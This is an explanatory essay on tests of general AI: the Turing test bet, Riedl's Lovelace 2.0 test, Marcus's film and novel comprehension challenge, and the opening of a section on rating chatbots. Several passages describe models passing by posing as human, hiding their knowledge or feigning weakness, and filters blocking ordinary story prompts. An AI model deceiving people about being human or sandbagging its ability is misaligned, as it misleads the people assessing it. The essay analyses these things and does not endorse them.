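Nobody appears to have run a test under either set of rules by December 2026. In their most recent estimates, forecasters expected a machine to pass fairly soon. In October 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test was May 10, 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. On the bet itself, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in Kurzweil's favor among 525 forecasters. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, listed a chance of only 52% for the same event. One possible reason for the gap is that the bet requires the committee to hold the test in time, as well as a machine good enough to pass. For the broader question about a general AI system, the median Metaculus forecast in October 2026 was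 November 8, 2030.

Actual trials have been much shorter. *Who are you?* (2026) surveys recent ones, including an online game in which over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, which GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 both passed, are among the longest with a fixed duration.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit. They ran 37 valid three-party games against GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and only one judge mistook it for the human. They excluded people with a background in computer science or philosophy because Turing said in 1952 that the questioner should not be an expert on machines. The Metaculus rules require the opposite. Judges took more than five minutes, and the researchers suggest that shorter limits may explain why machines passed in other studies.

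That explanation is plausible, but the choice of model could account for the result just as well. In a seven-minute experiment that Temtsin and colleagues review, the judge identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, so an older model could do badly even in a short interview. When Jones and Bergen held the time constant at 15 minutes, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) does report signs that longer AI-written group discussions were easier to recognize, but its participants only read the discussions and couldn't question anyone.

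The evidence on expertise is also mixed. Jones and Bergen (2023) found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting AI. In their later experiments, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. But none of these studies recruited experts, and participants who report knowing a lot about chatbots are a poor substitute for people who study chatbot failures professionally.

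In the later experiments, the undergraduates were more accurate than the paid participants, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Experts who question other experts could similarly ask about conference gossip. This would identify a machine without showing anything about its competence, and the bet's ban on confederates whom the judges know removes only part of the problem. All of these trials also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would do against a panel of specialists.

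### How a general system could fail

A two-hour interview with an expert gives a machine many chances to reveal that it isn't human, either by performing badly or by performing too well. It might answer a hard question in a second, or know both Portuguese tax law and the rules of cricket. One judge in Jones and Bergen's games decided that a partner was human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass, a machine has to hide its knowledge. Temtsin and colleagues point out that researchers in an earlier two-party experiment had told their model it was "pretty bad at math".

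Kurzweil saw part of this problem in 2002. The confederates can describe their own lives, but the machine has to invent a life and keep it consistent, which he thought most people could not do convincingly. Bergen now says, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Speed is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the organizers can delay every reply. Excess knowledge is harder to fix, but a capable system can probably learn to play someone who knows less. This arguably takes some general competence, since the system has to model what an ordinary person would know.

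Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The bet's rules allow false life stories, but this doesn't help a system that refuses on principle to claim that it is human. A judge can simply ask whether it is human. The confederates can truthfully say yes, so even a polite refusal to answer identifies the machine. The organizers could ban the question, but they would also have to ban every question about childhood, family and breakfast, which would leave little of the interview. Developers who want an honest system may therefore build one that fails this test however capable it is.

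This makes a failure much less informative than a pass. Suppose that 40% of general systems would pass a long expert interview, because the rest are too honest or too odd, and that 1% of narrow systems would. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar ones. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 40 and would raise an observer's probability that a system is general from 20% to 91%. A failure would lower it only to about 13%.

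## Writing a story to a judge's demands: the Lovelace 2.0 test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complained that Turing's game encourages programmers to become tricksters. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it produces something, such as a story, and its designer cannot explain how. The machine must be able to repeat the process, so a lucky hardware fault doesn't count.

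Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought that no machine could pass the original Lovelace test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also work out, given enough time, how it had produced its output. He thought this held even for a system that learns, since its designer could deduce what data it must have learned from.

Language models raise the opposite worry, because whether they pass depends on what counts as an explanation. Developers can explain in general terms how a model writes a story: training on text adjusts billions of numbers, and those numbers determine which word is likely to come next. If that explanation is enough, no model passes. But developers usually can't explain why a model gave the heroine a brother and not a sister, so if the test requires that much detail, even a bad model passes. Neither standard has much to do with how many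 kinds of task the system can handle.

### How the rounds work

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, kept the idea that creating things takes intelligence but dropped the requirement that nobody can explain the result. The judge knows from the start that the other party is a machine. The test then runs as follows:

1. The judge chooses a type of artifact, such as a story, a poem or a picture, and sets a constraint in ordinary language.
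2. A human referee, who is an expert on that type of artifact, can veto the request if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The system produces the artifact.
4. The judge decides whether it is a genuine example of its type and meets the constraint.
5. If it does, the judge asks for another artifact with two constraints, then three, and so on. The test ends at the first failure.

One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Any leading chatbot can now write such a story in seconds. In 2014 no story program could pass the test, mainly because most needed people to describe the story's world in advance.

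Artistic quality doesn't count in this test. In New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?*, Riedl points out that the average person can play Pictionary but can't produce a Picasso. Ignoring quality makes the test fair to a general system with no literary talent. The test is also fair to an honest system, because it doesn't require the system to pretend to be human.

A general system can still fail by refusing a request. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,000 story prompts to a range of models, and GPT-4o completed only 1,774 because safety filters blocked the rest.

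However, because the standard is low, a crude program could simply turn each constraint into a sentence: a boy loved a girl, aliens took him, a cat spoke, the girl saved the world. That is a terrible story, but it arguably meets every demand. A judge can rule out this trick by asking for connections between events instead of a list. For example, the judge could require that the cat's advice work only because of something the boy did before the aliens came.

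### The score

Riedl gives this formula for a system's score:

score = Σ *n*ᵢ / |*H*|

Here |*H*| is the number of judges and *n*ᵢ is the result from judge *i*. The paper describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but it defines *n*ᵢ as the first round that the system *fails*. Suppose a system passes 2 rounds with one judge, 5 with another and 8 with a third. The mean number passed is (2 + 5 + 8)/3 = 5. The first failures come in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the literal formula gives (3 + 6 + 9)/3 = 6. Counting rounds passed is more natural, but both versions rank systems the same way because their scores always differ by exactly one. Anyone who reports a score should specify which version they used.

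A score of 5 is harder to get than it may seem. Round *k* has *k* constraints, so a system that gets through five rounds has met 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 of them without a miss. If it meets each constraint with probability *q*, and the constraints are independent, it gets through *k* rounds with probability *q*^(*k*(*k*+1)/2). Adding up these probabilities for every *k* gives the average score:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | Chance of passing five rounds | Average rounds passed |
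|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 2.9 |
| 96% | 54% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 86% | 11.5 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 38.6 |

Real constraints interact and differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show an advantage of the design. Two systems that meet 99% and 99.9% of constraints would score almost the same on an ordinary benchmark, whereas here the second scores more than three times as high as the first.

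The disadvantage is that judges differ a lot. The three results in the example have a standard deviation of 3 rounds. With that much variation, an experimenter needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ≈ 141 judges per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-round difference between two systems, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Riedl suggests recording the judges' requests and giving the same ones to many systems. This would help because a strict judge would be equally strict with all of them. But publishing the requests would risk contamination.

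Riedl says the test provides no threshold for declaring a machine intelligent, and he described it to New Scientist as a tool for comparing systems. A score therefore has no likelihood ratio until someone chooses a cutoff. The obvious choice is a human baseline, set by having ordinary adults write stories for the same judges under the same time limit. No such baseline seems to exist, nor do any published Lovelace 2.0 scores for current models, so the evidence has to come from other studies of AI fiction.

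### Why a story might need general competence

Riedl singles out stories because he thinks they require common sense, planning, an understanding of emotions, and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know and want. For example, if one character hides a key while another is out of the room, the second character should look for it in the wrong place. A writer can get this wrong even if every sentence is grammatical. Riedl doesn't claim that every creative act requires humanlike intelligence.

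In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) explains why he expected this to be difficult for machines. People leave out whatever their readers already know. A news report about a bank robbery describes what made that robbery unusual, so a program that learns from such reports may never learn what happens in a typical robbery. Events in a story also depend on much earlier events, and the programs of the time handled such long-range connections badly. Riedl called the generation of plausible real-world stories "a strong, objective measure of general computational intelligence".

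A story proves little about a program when the program's makers choose the subject. Before they proposed the Lovelace Test, Bringsjord and Ferrucci built BRUTUS, which wrote short stories about betrayal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, a review of their book about BRUTUS, de Sousa called the stories intriguing and was impressed by their correct English prose. In a 1999 contest, only 25% of 2,000 voters identified the computer's story, according to a press report that Grand Text Auto (2008) quotes. But BRUTUS could do only a narrow task, and it would probably have failed if a judge had asked for a talking cat. Riedl's test gets its power more from the judge's constraints than from the story form.

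Language models are a harder case for Riedl's argument because they learned to write stories about talking cats, betrayal or anything else from the kind of text he expected to be inadequate. Either they have acquired much of the knowledge he listed or a story can succeed without it.

### What readers think of AI fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers from top American writing programs with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same prompts and wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers chose between a human's passage and a model's without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

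*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the experts preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons. General readers chose the AI passage for its writing quality 50–62% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time. After that, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of comparisons, and general readers chose it about 70% of the time. The median cost was $81 per author.

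Training GPT-4o on Margaret Atwood's novels presumably doesn't make it better at law or cooking, yet this sort of training reversed the experts' verdict. Literary quality therefore seems to depend heavily on a narrow skill, so Riedl was right to leave it out of the score. The experts' first verdict, on prompted models, may no longer hold because the models date from 2024.

General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how the imagery worked. General readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the experts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split across earlier studies, in which lay readers often favored AI writing and experts favored human writing. A Lovelace judge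 has an easier job, because people are more likely to agree on whether a story has a talking cat than on whether a passage is beautiful.

A Lovelace judge also knows that a machine wrote the story, which might bias the verdict. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no clear evidence of such a bias. Readers rated short stories 4.72 on average when they were labelled as human-written, 4.52 when labelled as AI-written and 4.37 when unlabelled. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

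Models do very well at following story prompts, which is the most relevant skill here. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers scored 15 long AI stories produced by three methods. The methods averaged 92 to 96 out of 100 for following the prompt, but only 81 to 84 for plot and 72 to 82 for style and creativity. Lovelace 2.0 counts only how well a story follows the prompt, so it measures what current systems do best. Replacing the judges with software wouldn't easily fix this, since *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that automatic ratings of creativity have problems too.

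### The same story again and again

Readers in these studies judge one or two passages at a time, so they can miss a weakness that appears only across many stories. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes 11,800 stories written by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 50 for each of 236 countries. The stories contained national symbols but overwhelmingly shared one plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events.

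Larger models have a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with stories of 200 to 300 words that people had posted on Reddit. For each comparison, they took three stories written from the same prompt and determined which of two had a narrative more similar to the third. Software made most of these comparisons and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

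A candidate story from the same model as the reference was usually the closer match 80–90% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer to it than a machine's only 30.8% of the time. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to help.

The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because the human stories came from many authors while each model's stories were compared with one another. One person who wrote fifty stories might also repeat a few plots. But this can't explain why different companies' models resemble one another. When the software had to match a reference story by a model with either a human's story or a model's, it chose the human's only 9–17% of the time.

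In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found the same clustering in longer fiction. They collected 10,272 human stories, had a model infer a prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five AI models, which wrote 51,336 stories. The human and AI stories together averaged nearly 5,000 words each. Another model then described each story's plot, characters and use of time. A classifier separated human from AI stories using only these descriptions, with no information about style, and scored 93.2 out of 100. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

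Software can also recognize AI prose by its style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models now do this as well as specialized detectors. But fine-tuning can hide the style. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, a detector caught 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Being recognizable as AI doesn't affect a Lovelace score, because the judge already knows the author is a machine, and a recognizable style doesn't imply a lack of competence.

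Sameness matters more because the scoring rule doesn't penalize it. A system could give every judge the same plot in a different setting, as long as each story met its constraints. A judge who suspects this could ask for five stories from one premise, no two with the same plot. This seems reasonable to ask of an average person with a free afternoon, and it targets a known weakness.

### Keeping a long story straight

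Longer stories test whether a system can keep track of what it has already written. Li and colleagues asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had an AI checker look for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes or an event that happens on two dates. GPT-5 averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52. Errors about facts and time were the most common.

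A stricter checker finds many more errors than these near-perfect figures show. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used a different AI checker and counted every contradiction it reported. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, averaged about 8 per 10,000 words when it wrote a story in one go. The newer model is very unlikely to be 70 times worse, so most of the gap must come from the checkers. A human judge would also have to choose how strict to be, and that choice could decide the score in a test that ends at the first failure.

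Length is becoming less of an obstacle. Wan and Chen built a system that writes one chapter at a time and keeps notes on its characters, past events and unresolved plot threads. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it produced stories of about 95,000 words with 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in the final chapters, which is no worse than the model's rate when it wrote a short story directly. At that rate, a whole novel would contain almost 70 contradictions. It is hard to tell whether the system falls short of human writers without knowing how many contradictions the same checker would find in a human novel.

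Readers can easily overlook such errors. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) reports an average coherence rating of 4.45, apparently out of 5, for AI-written books, but the readers saw only five passages from each book. Someone who hasn't read both chapter 2 and chapter 19 can't notice a contradiction between them. The Lovelace rules don't specify a length, and a judge who asks only for short stories won't test whether the AI can keep a long one consistent.

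### Writing a film plot with a hidden AI

A May 2026 study by Yan, Jin and colleagues, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested whether people could tell humans from AI during group tasks that included story writing. The study put 786 people into online groups of three, most of which included one or two AI agents. In a ten-minute text chat, each group ranked survival equipment after a plane crash, debated what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, or developed a film plot that began "In the year 2045, the world's first AGI unexpectedly..." Nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI. Afterwards, they labeled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

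Across all tasks, participants labeled 32% of the AI agents and 28% of the humans as AI. The researchers measured detection with *d′*, which compares these two rates and is 0 when people are guessing. It was 0.12 overall and 0.22 for the film task, neither clearly different from 0. In groups with two people and one agent, however, a statistical model using features of the conversation such as vocabulary and tone identified the agent 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

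The film task was a very easy test of story writing. The plot had to start with the given sentence and make AGI central, and nobody checked what each member contributed. The agents wrote messages of no more than 20 words, often with deliberate spelling mistakes. Half of the agents were told to be skeptical and dismissive, with replies such as "not convinced", which require no understanding of the plot. In the groups with two humans and one agent, people did no better than chance at detecting these agents or the supportive ones.

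This result is therefore weak evidence of general competence, much like a pass in a short imitation game. The participants also had no reason to be suspicious, whereas Lovelace judges know they are dealing with a machine and are trying to defeat it. The study would have given much better evidence if each group member had written a full scene to the others' demands.

### Could a fiction specialist score well?

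A model trained only on novels would still learn a lot from them about people, causes and everyday life. It could probably handle the abducted boy, the talking cat and many further twists, and so earn a good score. But its competence would be narrow, and it might be unable to write a computer program, check an invoice or learn a new board game.

Nobody seems to have tested a modern system of this kind, and the nearest examples all start from models with broad training. LongWriter-Zero, which its developers tuned for long writing, made 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words in Li and colleagues' study, about six times GPT-5's rate. So specialized models haven't outperformed general ones so far, although the underlying models also differ in size and quality.

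A system might also cheat by copying. Riedl argued that constraints make the test "Google-proof", meaning that nobody can pass by looking up an existing story. *Frankentext* (2025) suggests that this is only partly true. Researchers had Google's Gemini assemble stories from fragments of human writing, and about 74% of the text was copied. More specific prompts reduced this to 68%, and the stories were still mostly coherent and faithful to the prompt. Ordinary constraints evidently don't stop a system from copying most of its text, though a general model had to choose the fragments and join them.

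The best way to expose a specialist is to hide another kind of task inside the story. Riedl allows any constraint that a judge can express in ordinary language, so a judge could demand that:

- two characters play a card game the judge has just invented, with every move legal and the loser making one identifiable mistake;
- a suspect's alibi depends on a bus timetable that the judge supplies, and the detective finds the only flaw in it;
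- a cook adapts a recipe for four people to serve seven, and the dish fails because of one wrong quantity.

The judge can check each of these without literary taste. Choosing constraints at random would make preparation harder still. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes writing tasks that combine a random theme, a random rule about form and a required word, each from a list of 20. Those lists allow 8,000 combinations. Random selection also prevents a judge from returning to favorite riddles.

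Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of general systems and 80% of fiction specialists pass five rounds of ordinary plot constraints. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so a pass barely helps to tell them apart. Now suppose that the judge adds two hidden tasks, and that a general system has a 95% chance of completing each one while a specialist has a 30% chance. The pass rates fall to 81% and 7%, and the ratio rises to about 11. If an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general, a pass on the plot constraints alone would raise that to 22%, while a pass that included the hidden tasks would raise it to 74%.

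The referee could hinder this strategy. An expert on fiction can tell whether an average person could write a story with a flashback, but may not know whether that person could find the flaw in a bus timetable. Organizers could check by giving the hidden tasks to a few dozen adults first and keeping only the tasks that most of them can do.

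## Answering questions about new films and novels: Marcus's comprehension challenge

In 2014, soon after the news about Eugene Goostman, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, proposed replacing Turing's game with a comprehension challenge. It would test whether machines could understand stories written by other people, rather than write one to order as in the Lovelace 2.0 test. As he recalls in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, the goal was a program that could watch any TV show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed.

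Like Levesque, Marcus objected that a machine could do well in Turing's game by dodging questions. When Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program replied that it couldn't choose right now and would think about it later. A judge might forgive that reply in small talk with a supposed teenager, but it would plainly be a failure in Marcus's challenge, where the judge has seen the film too and knows what a good answer has to mention. As in the Lovelace 2.0 test, the machine doesn't have to pass as human. It could still bluff if the questions are vague, since "it was really about family" fits many films.

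Marcus and two colleagues, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, first looked for a single test to replace Turing's. They soon decided on several, reasoning that no single test could measure intelligence, just as none measures athletic ability. About 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 and agreed on the idea of a competition with multiple events. Marcus hoped the comprehension challenge would be one of them. In a survey of proposed tests that accompanies Marcus's article, the journalist John Pavlus wrote that explaining the contents of a video narrative was still science fiction.

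### Retelling a story

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) had already suggested testing machines on stories. It described seven scenarios that could serve as milestones on the way to AGI. In one, a machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children. It starts with picture books, where it has to match the characters in the text with those in the drawings. Later it has to act as a critic, which includes working out the author's purpose and deciding whether the book is good.

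In another scenario, the machine retells a story in a different form. It might turn a written story into a film sequence, or watch a cartoon and describe it in words. Researchers could give children the same material and compare the results. Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the roadmap, and a colleague had already worked out the details of a related scenario, a preschool for a robot or virtual character. One of the roadmap's sample preschool tasks is to say where an absent character will think a ball is after someone has moved it.

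Asking a machine to retell a story tests whether it can select what matters. Marcus's questions don't test this, because a question about Walter White's motive, for example, already shows that the motive matters. The judge should still ask follow-up questions, because a program could produce a passable retelling by shortening sentences and swapping in synonyms. Such a program would have trouble with questions about something the original only implied.

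### A worked example

Here is a short scene written for this purpose:

> Dana's father is selling his piano. A woman plays a few bars and offers the full price. He says he forgot to mention that a pedal sticks. She says that's fine. He says there may be woodworm. She takes out her checkbook. "Also, it's haunted," he says. Dana fetches the woman's coat.

A surface question would be "What does the father say is wrong with the pedal?" The rubric, the written grading criteria, needs only one line, which gives one point for saying that the pedal sticks. A program could earn this point by searching for the word "pedal".

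A question about an unstated motive would be "Why does the father keep mentioning faults?" No sentence in the scene contains the answer. A reasonable rubric gives one point for each of the following:

- The answer says that he doesn't want to part with the piano.
- It points out that he raises the faults only after the woman has offered the full price.
- It explains that a merely honest seller would have no reason to claim that the piano is haunted.
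- It presents any further explanation, such as that the piano belonged to his late wife, as a guess.

A pass might require three points, including the first. The judge could also test humor by asking which line is the joke and why. A good answer would pick the line about the haunting and explain that the father has run out of believable excuses.

Now suppose the father has the woman sign a list of the faults, never mentions a ghost, and happily takes her check. He is probably protecting himself against a later complaint. A system that has learned from many stories that people are reluctant to sell old pianos might give the same answer to both versions. It would get no credit if the judge required correct answers to both.

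### The bet with Brundage

Marcus later used the challenge in public bets about AGI. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet based on five tasks, which he had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The first task was to watch movies and explain accurately what was going on. A system would have to complete at least three of the five to count as AGI.

A longer list followed on December 30, 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

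In the film task, the system watches a mainstream movie it hasn't seen before, without reading reviews. It has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize the movie without giving away spoilers or making anything up. It also has to answer questions about who the characters are, what their conflicts and motivations are, how these changed, and what the twist was.

The task for novels is similar. The system reads new mainstream novels, again without reviews, and has to reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflict and motivation. Its answers have to include things ordinary readers would understand even though the text leaves them unsaid.

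The other eight tasks are writing short biographies and obituaries, mastering the basics of a new video game, writing legal briefs, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. An AI that did everything except the books, screenplays and discoveries would score seven, so Brundage needs at least one of those three. Passing the film and novel tasks isn't enough for him to win the bet, but if AI fails both, it must pass all eight of the others.

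A panel that both men agree on will judge the results. If no system has done a task, the panel can still decide that the task was feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The rules allow some tailoring to each task but exclude a collection of ten completely separate systems.

Films are often ambiguous, and a reader asked what an AI should say when people who have seen a film five times still disagree about it. One of the bettors replied in the comments on Marcus and Brundage that a great answer would be "hard to say, here are some considerations in each direction". Another reader complained that the bet doesn't deal with flukes. This is a fair criticism of the film task, which mentions only one movie, but less so of the novel task, which includes the word "reliably".

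Neither man appears to have published a verdict on any of the ten tasks by December 2026. Marcus remains skeptical in general. He told a summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Ajansı's December 2026 Turkish-language report *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

In an undated forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. They evidently expected Brundage to lose on other tasks.

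### Scores on films and novels

No benchmark matches the bet's film or novel task exactly, but three from 2026 come fairly close.

Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, used 61 complete sound films from 1963 or earlier that had been box-office hits and are probably out of copyright. Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about plot, character, symbolism, the order of events, and what the audience knows that the characters don't.

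*CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses film clips of up to five minutes. It has 1,600 multiple-choice questions and 316 open-ended ones, written with the help of AI models and all checked by people. For novels, *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has questions about 103 full-length books. A model wrote the questions using the books' text and their online encyclopedia entries, but the systems tested could use only the text.

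| Benchmark | Material | Best AI score | Best score without the film or book | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamman and colleagues | Whole films | 61.1% | 26.6% | 82.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, multiple choice | Short clips | 67.7% | 33.2% (one model tested) | 77.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Whole novels | Above 64.8% | 11.7% | None reported |

The gap between the best model and people on whole films is larger than it looks, because guessing alone would score 25%. A test-taker who can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. By that formula, the best model could answer about 48% of the questions without guessing, and the people about 76%. The people were members of the research team answering questions their colleagues had written, and they could go back to the film as needed, so ordinary viewers might do worse. Some of the team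 members' errors came from questions with more than one defensible answer.

These scores are a minimum for what AI could do in December 2026. Only Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter version of Google's Gemini 3, processed the whole films with sound. Du and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Liu and colleagues tested no models newer than the first half of 2026. The results don't show that current models fail the bet's film task, or that any model passes it.

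Marcus wanted open questions. On these, the best model in Liu and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 45.6 out of 100. That score is hard to interpret because the human volunteers answered only multiple-choice questions. Grading is also uncertain. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of two human experts' scores. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.75 with each other, so the judge agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, but even the experts disagreed a fair amount about how to score answers.

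Neither film benchmark has a category for humor, so there is no score for knowing when to laugh.

Much of the models' success came from dialogue. In Bamman and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.1% from a transcript alone but 39.3% from 256 silent frames. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on Liu and colleagues' questions about plot and social relationships when it had only the sound. It could often tell when someone spoke and what they said, but it was very poor at marking the speaker's face. A model can therefore answer a plot question correctly without following the scene the way a viewer would.

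### Answers that leak before the screening

Old films and famous novels are a poor substitute for new ones because people have discussed them online for years. Bamman and colleagues asked three leading models questions about films, giving them only each film's title and year. The models answered about 40% correctly, which corresponds to knowing about a fifth of the answers after allowing for guesses. They did especially well on symbolism and representation, which critics like to write about, and much worse on specific visual details, so the questions that sound deepest may be the easiest to answer from memory.

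The researchers removed 151 of their 779 questions so that the models would score at about chance without the film. Du and colleagues were stricter, dropping every question that any of four models could answer without the book. This filter accounted for most of the cuts from 11,584 questions to 1,124.

Filtering makes the scores more trustworthy but changes what the test measures. If a model can answer all the obvious questions about a character's motives from memory, the remaining questions may be about details such as who was smoking. Such questions test attention more than understanding. Novels pose another problem because Du and colleagues chose only books with an informative encyclopedia entry, which new novels usually lack.

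Requiring a new film, as the bet does, is a better solution. The judges could show the system a film before its release and write their questions the same day. They should avoid sequels and adaptations, because a system trained on the book already has most of the film's content. The test is hard to repeat because each film stops being new as soon as the reviews appear.

### Guessing from the genre

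A new film can still be predictable. In a romantic comedy, the couple who argue in the first scene will probably end up together, and a system could explain their motives quite well without watching the rest. Liu and colleagues checked for this guessing by giving one model, MiMo-v2.5, the questions and answer options without the clips. It got 33% right, compared with 55% when it could see and hear the clips. They had already tried to make guessing harder by writing more tempting wrong options for questions that weaker models answered correctly.

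A reader of Marcus and Brundage suggested an "Agatha Christie test", in which the AI reads a new murder mystery and must name the killer and the method. Naming the killer is a weak test by itself, because a random guess among six suspects is right one time in six, and a system that always picks the least likely suspect would probably do better. The method is much harder to guess. A judge can also ask which clues ruled out the other suspects, or use paired versions of a scene like the two about the piano.

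### What a good viewer might be unable to do

A system must know a lot about people to explain everyone's motives in an unreleased film, including the ones nobody mentions. A program built from canned replies could not do it. But the test only requires the system to watch and answer questions. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their story tests ignore how a system interacts with its surroundings. A system could explain every step of the robbery in a heist film and still be unable to plan a dinner party, because explaining the screenwriter's plan doesn't require it to make a plan of its own.

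A system specialized for films could therefore be a serious problem for this test. Bamman and colleagues had one model write a minute-by-minute description of each film and then answer questions from its own descriptions. It scored 58.9%, almost the same as when it watched the film directly. Developers could improve a system like this for years without teaching it to do anything except describe films and answer questions about them. Adams and colleagues worry about a related trick for long lists of tasks, in which developers connect many specialized programs with a simple switch that picks the right one. The bet's rule against ten separate systems addresses this trick, but it doesn't make the film task alone a better test of general competence.

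General systems can fail these tests for reasons unrelated to understanding. A capable system that handles only text can't watch a film, though it could still take the novel test. One company's content filter blocked some of Liu and colleagues' clips, so its model couldn't answer the questions about them.

The test also doesn't require the system to learn anything that lasts beyond the film. Another reader of Marcus and Brundage proposed that a person should be able to explain to an AI why its answer was wrong, after which it could answer a new class of questions. A judge could add this to the film test by correcting one misreading, such as failing to notice that a narrator was lying, and then showing the system a second film with a different kind of liar.

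## Rating free conversation: the Alexa Prize and Chatbot Arena

Judges of a chat about dogs or a bad week at work have no checklist of what a good answer must mention, as they would for questions about a film they had watched. The simplest way to score such a chat is to ask people how much they liked it. Amazon did this in the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams that it launched in 2016, and the website Chatbot Arena has done it with millions of votes. In both cases people know that they are talking to a machine, so a system doesn't lose points for admitting that it is one, but it can still score better than it deserves by being charming.

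### Twenty minutes with a socialbot

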